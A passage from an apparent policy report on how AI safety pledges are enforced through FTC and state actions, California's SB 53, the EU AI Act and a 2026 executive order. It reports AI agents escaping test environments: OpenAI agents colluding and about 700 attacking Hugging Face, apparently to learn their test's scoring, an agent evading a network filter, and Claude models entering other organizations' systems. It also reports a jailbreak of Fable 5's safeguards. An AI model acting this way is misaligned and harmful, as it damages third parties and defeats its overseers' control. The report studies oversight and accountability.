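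That reversal leaves the theory behind enforcing pledges largely intact. DiResta describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC has stopped penalizing an AI tool just because someone might misuse it but still pursues companies for false statements about their products. A broken safety promise belongs with the false statements. In July 2026 the agency proposed a broader view of deception, under which a company might mislead users by secretly steering a model away from accurate answers. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers tell customers and doubted that the FTC would have a viable case under the proposal. A written pledge to test and report would at least give the agency a definite statement to start from.

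### The 2026 inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, a day after six of them signed the voluntary accord at the White House. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began that summer. During those months, companies disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The most serious case was in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the agency is examining alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

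On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and let the agency gather evidence before any lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter most for the pledges, because investigators could use them with the safeguard records to compare what a company told customers about safety with what it did.

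On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) explained that the timing was a concern for Anthropic because it was presenting its share offering to investors the same day. The company had warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, and that the government would probably keep scrutinizing it disproportionately. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but named none.

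As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also includes METR, the evaluator both companies had used to analyse their incidents. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He has also said that the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, a view that makes the companies easier to hold responsible.

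The FTC has not so far publicly tied the inquiry to the White House or Seoul pledges. Google, whose late report is the clearest example of a missed promise, is not among the companies that Curi lists as having received document demands. If the agency starts comparing promises with conduct, it will find more to compare at a company that has published detailed safety policies than at one that has published almost nothing. Anthropic's rivals could conclude that they should put less in writing.

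State governments have moved faster. Kelley Drye noted in 2023 that state consumer protection laws give them nearly the same authority over deception as the FTC has. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands. The suits mostly concern harm to children. But according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, the states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and they cite the agents that hacked other companies. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

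Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation and a pause in OpenAI's testing of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted 100,000 misled users as 100,000 violations, the penalty would be $1 billion, and it could apply to a first offence. Meta agreed in August to an even larger sum, an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers on its platforms. But the Arkansas claim rests on what OpenAI told users about ChatGPT. A promise made to governments in Seoul would help a state only if it could show that the promise had reached those users and mattered to them.

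## The same promises under law: California and the European Union

Consumer protection law addresses a broken safety promise only indirectly, through the customers it may have misled. California and the European Union have turned several of the White House and Seoul promises directly into legal duties. These duties apply to largely the same companies and require largely the same documents, but an authority can now fine a company that fails to produce them. If restrictions hold because of penalties, companies should comply with these laws better than they kept their pledges.

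### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

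Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles the risks of using a model internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

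By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. The report can be a model card. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helps with weapons, carries out cyberattacks or crimes without supervision, or escapes control.

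The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages that risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. It must report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities about dangers. A company that breaks its publication, reporting, truthfulness or compliance duties can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect.

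These rules would have weakened some of the excuses that companies gave in 2025. Google defended its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by arguing that a preview was not a release. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have tried to claim that exception, but anyone could use the preview. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 replaces that judgement with a computing threshold, although outsiders often have to estimate how much computing a company used. The attorney general also doesn't have to show that a broken promise mattered to customers, and can seek a fine for a first offence.

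SB 53 omits the most demanding promise from Seoul, to stop when safeguards can't keep a model's risk below the company's thresholds. It requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but failing to stop violates the law only if the company's own framework promises to stop.

The fine is also small. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. In the two-firm example, a penalty deters only if it exceeds what a firm gains by breaking the rule. A company that gains more than $1 million by skipping a safeguard would still profit, unless the state counted many violations or the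 publicity did more damage than the fine.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

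The Act states these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it some other way. The safety chapter commits signatories to much of what companies promised in Seoul, including going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

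| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it | Publish it and comply with it | Code signatories follow it and give it to the Commission; a public summary only where needed |
| Changes | Announce them and give reasons | Publish a justification within 30 days | Code signatories record what changed and why |
| New models | Report publicly, with no set date | Publish a report by release | Code signatories report to the Commission, normally by release |
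| Stopping | Don't deploy if the risk stays above the company's threshold | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Code signatories proceed only if risk is acceptable; the Commission can demand withdrawal |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fine can be much larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, which could exceed its gain from releasing a model early. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models and require companies to restrict or recall them. The Seoul text left this kind of outside check to the companies' discretion.

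Meta declined to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright provisions. A company that declined the White House commitments had fewer promises to keep, but Meta has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the Code. The Commission has also indicated that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. The AI Act therefore gives reluctant companies a reason to sign that they did not have with either earlier pledge.

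xAI's partial signature also shows that safety terms are not always the ones a company resists most. It accepted the chapter that corresponds most closely to the Seoul commitments and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Copyright rules can restrict the data a company trains on, while the safety chapter leaves the company to define much of what counts as acceptable risk.

### Did the threat of a fine change what companies published?

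There is no clear case of a company that ignored the Seoul deadline and then published a framework once a law required one. Such a case would be good evidence that penalties matter. Mistral and Zhipu, two of the eight signatories without a framework, still had none in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect and ten months after the European duties began.

This doesn't show that the laws failed. Mistral signed the European Code, but it could have complied without outsiders seeing anything, because the Code has companies send their frameworks to the Commission and publish only a summary where needed. The Commission's power to fine did not begin until 2 August 2026, two months after the latest check.

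California's law may not cover most of the eight. IBM and Samsung easily pass the revenue test, but they must have a framework only if they have trained a model above the computing threshold. The California Legislature chose this scope to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The companies most likely to pass both tests, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had already published frameworks voluntarily, so the law could hardly raise the number of frameworks among them.

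In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, the trade publication Maginative noted in *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* that the bill's requirements resembled the Seoul commitments but would have "legal teeth".

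The law did produce new documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with SB 53. The framework covers hacking, biological and other weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

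Anthropic describes much of this as an evolution of what it had done for years. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it says reflects best practice even where that goes beyond the law. It predicted that SB 53 would ensure that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not. It did so openly and explained the decision at length, but the promise was part of the policy that it treats as voluntary.

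A company with two documents can put what it is sure to do in the one with legal force and what it hopes to do in the other. The attorney general could argue that both are frameworks under SB 53, which defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in court. Even if it failed, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would cover whatever the company says about either document.

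Other companies' revisions suggest that the law may lead companies to write more. xAI's December 2025 revision, published weeks before SB 53 took effect, and Meta's April 2026 rewrite both added more commitments than they loosened. Both companies may have been adding content that the statute requires and their earlier frameworks lacked. But SB 53 also allows a company to back away from a commitment, as Meta did from "Do not release", if it publishes a justification. Revisions as a whole showed no sign of becoming more open after the law took effect.

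xAI's next revision, in June 2026, looks harder to reconcile with the law, because the company loosened many commitments without publishing any account that Zhu could find. If xAI is large enough for SB 53 to apply and published no justification within 30 days, it probably broke the rule. The company could still dispute whether the changes were material, because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, the statute doesn't define "material modification". This would be a simpler case than most, since the attorney general would only have to compare two texts and look for an explanation.

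### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires extra safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them.

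OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the report published with the model. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

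Critics attacked both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release if they were unclear.

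A year earlier, OpenAI could have treated a departure from its framework as an internal matter. Under SB 53, it had to argue that it had complied, and a court could in principle decide whether its reading was right. But the court would be interpreting a text that OpenAI wrote, and any ambiguity would favour the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company chooses its own plan, may change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

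The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action over the complaint appears to have followed.

### A hack outside the definition

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

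Under the statute's definitions, an agent can break into another company's servers without triggering a report. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently injured nobody. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which requires far greater losses. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

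On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, none of them California, New York or Illinois, turned instead to older laws and wrote to OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) led, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it could test them safely.

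California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. He is suing under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

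Reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53, although Bonta is the only official who can enforce it. The available remedies may explain why. The penalty under SB 53 is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A general law against unfair business practices lets Bonta ask for more, and he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains. He also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive.

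Some enforcement may be happening out of sight. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services won't publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. In the EU, the Commission can demand information without announcing it, and it must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. A fine in the first few months of its new powers would have been surprisingly fast, so the lack of one is weak evidence about whether the threat of fines will work.

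### Checking the work

SB 53 requires a company to publish its claims about safety, but the state has no routine way to check whether they are true. A legal duty to follow a framework doesn't make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company is following it. Whistleblowers help, but the law's new protections cover only employees responsible for managing serious risks, and a late amendment removed contractors.

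Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier companies, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them. They propose audits by independent specialists with access to confidential information, and describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best that current practice offers, and the second relies less on what the company tells the auditor. The two highest aren't yet feasible, and only the top one would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

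Illinois has gone furthest in this direction with a law, signed in July 2026, that is the first to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. It also raises the maximum penalty to $3 million per violation, according to *AI: The Washington Report* (Hecht, Vitek and colleagues, 2026). New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, adds a duty to register with the state. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an outside auditor with access to OpenAI's tests could have assessed the claim about autonomy. But auditors who check a company against its own framework would still face the problem Zhu identified, that each time the framework is loosened, the looser version becomes the new standard.

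The state laws may not last either. A statute is harder to repeal than a company policy is to change, but Congress can override state law, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law preempts it. A bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while setting federal requirements for transparency and outside audits. Hecht and colleagues reported in August that many observers expected the draft to stall in committee.

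## Voluntary review under government pressure: the June 2026 executive order

California and the European Union turned company promises into legal duties. In June 2026 the Trump administration instead set up a voluntary federal review of new models, without a statutory basis. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic, and the company withdrew its two newest models from all customers. Critics concluded that the review was voluntary only in name.

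### The order and the unpublished framework

Anthropic alarmed Washington in April 2026 when it gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws. By 5 May, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to let the government assess their models before release (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements.

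The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. A draft order that Politico published in May proposed a 90-day voluntary review window. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing, and Roll Call (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PPC Land reports pushback from industry, including from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the window to 30 days.

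Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using secret tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

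In the order's text, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, although many reports describe them as running up to public release. The public may therefore wait longer, and the order sets no limit on how much longer. It also doesn't specify what happens if reviewers find a serious flaw. It states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

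Companies give the government access to the model, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The order doesn't mention training data or companies' own test results, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participants may face probing questions about both. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the review. The safety frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul often cover both hacking and biological weapons.

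The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share the job of setting up the tests. The Brennan Center reports that the cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff. The Commerce Department also has a small testing centre, long known as CAISI, which had worked with Anthropic on Fable 5's safeguards. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

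The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. On 4 August officials discussed it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those present agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported, but the administration said it would not publish the framework. The tests and the threshold are secret, although the framework itself is not classified, according to The Next Web.

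For now, the reviews will cover only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

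This secrecy makes the arrangement harder to assess than the Seoul commitments. Outsiders could count the missing safety frameworks after the Paris deadline, but they can't tell which companies have submitted models for federal review and which have declined.

### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the general public.

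At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Both sides therefore confirm that government action caused the suspension, although Anthropic decided to extend it to American users.

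The government's reasons are less clear. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

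Anthropic then ran its own tests and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The government has not published its evidence, so the public has only Anthropic's side of the technical dispute. Officials did have a reason for caution, because only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from accessing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

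Some suspect another motive, because the administration and Anthropic were already in dispute. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its usage policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge blocked the label in March on the grounds that it was retaliation against protected speech. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted government requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If those requests came before the directive, officials sought voluntary action before using compulsion. Bove doesn't date the requests, and nothing published shows that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility.

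Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

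Anthropic also made the government promises that outlast the order. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The company itself pledged earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work with government testers and a "significant compute allocation" for their research. These commitments are also voluntary, but Anthropic made them just after losing its best product for more than two weeks.

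### Licensing without a statute?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now sets the standards a powerful model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public may have it. A licensing agency does the same things, but Congress has not authorized one. The Center accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. Its evidence comes mainly from three models that the government held back that June.

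| Model | What happened | What the government used | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic cut off all users on 12 June | Export controls | Government let selected US organizations back in from 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic cut off all users on 12 June | Export controls | Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a stricter classifier |
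| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited its 26 June launch to a small group | A request | Government cleared a broad launch by 8 July |

GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for the Center's argument. The government used a binding order for the two Anthropic models, which shows that it can compel a company but not that companies treat its requests as orders. OpenAI received only a request. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI added that it didn't believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. It still limited the launch and shared its partner list with the government. None of the 2023 or 2024 pledges produced as clear a case of a company objecting to a costly restriction and following it anyway.

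The Center attributes OpenAI's compliance to what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, calling the export controls an "implicit threat" to every future model. It also points to the Pentagon dispute, after which OpenAI quickly signed a defence contract. The timing fits, but the Center is inferring the motive. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI described the limited launch as the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. Altman may also have agreed with part of the request. He said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

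The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached a similar conclusion, calling the system licensing "in disguise". It argued from Fable's suspension that companies refusing the tests will likely face retaliation. The case doesn't quite support this, because Anthropic had cooperated with testing, working with the US government to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. There is no public example of a company punished for refusing. All three holds also came before the August framework existed, so they show little about how it works.

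The administration describes the scheme as a voluntary partnership to protect American computer systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country's lead in AI. The Congressional Research Service likewise says the order stops short of formal licensing, but suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension affects industry compliance.

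Other evidence favours the critics. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the two models, so it had needed one for 18 days. Even before the executive order, Anthropic had told the European Commission that it needed US permission to share Mythos, according to people CNBC interviewed. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael made the threat more explicit when he told The Information that export controls can keep AI laboratories in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

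The public record supports a narrower claim than the Center's. The government has twice held back models without a statute written for the purpose, once by order and once by request, and companies have reason to expect it could do so again. Whether it now decides on every major release is unknown, largely because the framework is secret.

### The price of an unwritten rule

Companies that broke the Seoul commitments risked poor grades from nonprofits and a critical letter from parliamentarians. Anthropic, by contrast, had its leading model suspended within hours. The company had recently reached a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. In June, before the suspension, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that American laboratories would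 join the reviews, if only to prevent more invasive regulation. The suspension gave them another reason to join.

The threat works better when companies know how to avoid it. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm gained 2 by dropping a restriction while its rival kept it. Suppose a suspended firm loses 10, and a firm that defies the government has a 40 percent chance of being suspended. If firms that cooperate are never suspended, defiance brings an expected loss of 4, which is more than the gain of 2, so the firm cooperates. If firms that cooperate still face a 30 percent chance, defiance adds only 1 to the expected loss, which is less than the gain. Firms respond to the difference between the two risks, so even a severe penalty deters poorly if it also falls on firms that comply.

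These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's suspension after weeks of joint testing suggests that the second risk is not zero. Cooperation probably still helped, since Anthropic regained access after working with officials and OpenAI waited only 12 days for clearance. But a company can't rely on that when planning a launch. Anthropic argued that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

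The three conditions for accountability that Rost applied (information, debate and judgment) are met out of order here. In the case of Fable 5, the government imposed a consequence before publicly explaining its evidence, and Anthropic could answer only in blog posts and private meetings. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), 28 organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework, while accepting that parts might have to stay secret. A government has good reason to keep the exact hacking tests secret, but less reason to withhold the procedure for using them.

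Secrecy also makes equal treatment hard to check. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that firms officials haven't briefed may stay out because they know too little about the review. The coalition fears that the arrangement will entrench the largest companies. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government recalled one company's model for something its rivals' models could also do. The Center for American Progress describes worse possibilities, such as officials giving one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the present rules outsiders might not find out if it did.

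In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Such a statute would also limit what officials could demand. Without one, they can press a company to loosen its restrictions as easily as to tighten them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, began when the company refused to remove two of its restrictions. By late September the administration had changed direction again and was endorsing what Trump called corporate "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

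## The September 2026 White House accord and the pauses before it

The White House endorsed self-policing at the end of a summer in which AI agents repeatedly got out of their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic and OpenAI then stopped some of their training and testing. Their reasons matter because stopping work is the most expensive step any AI pledge has called for.

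### What the companies stopped

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how their test was scored.

| Date | What the company stopped | How long | Background |
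|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on its Astra model that fell short of stricter controls | Not stated | OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
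| Described 31 August | Anthropic: external tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Break-ins by its own models |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in added safeguards | New incidents involving its agents |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests |

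OpenAI described its August training pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. News agencies disagreed about what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release.

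### Why they stopped

None of the reported reasons for the pauses refers to the White House or Seoul commitments. Each pause followed an incident or a worrying test result, while journalists and state officials were watching both companies closely.

OpenAI's safety framework, in which it promises to halt development at the Critical level, may have contributed to one pause. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it stopped the work that did not meet its controls, which is roughly how an if-then commitment is meant to operate. But OpenAI had good reasons to pause even without the framework. It had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents less than three weeks earlier, and the letter from 15 attorneys general was four days old. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model, limiting its full hacking abilities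 to a small group of testers.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not, but its revised policy left it free to pause when it saw fit. It paused about six months later, after its models had broken into real organizations, so a pause evidently did not require a written promise.

Self-interest explains much of this. A firm in the two-firm example gains by dropping a restriction, but a company whose agents are breaking into other people's servers may gain nothing by carrying on, since it risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and needs time to fix the fault. Stopping for a few weeks can then be the better choice even if its rivals continue.

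OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception. The company gave up a planned release because of internal test results, before the model had harmed anyone outside. But it did so about a week after the 20 September incident, when another escape would have been especially damaging. Any pledge would be harder to keep at a company that got a dangerous test result but had no recent scandal, and the 2026 pauses don't show what a company would do in that case.

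Both companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument, because a company that has just paused would benefit if its rivals had to pause too. Even so, it was describing a prisoner's dilemma that it had faced when it paused.

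### Calls for coordination

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Employees signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

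Three days later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He held that each company could make these decisions alone.

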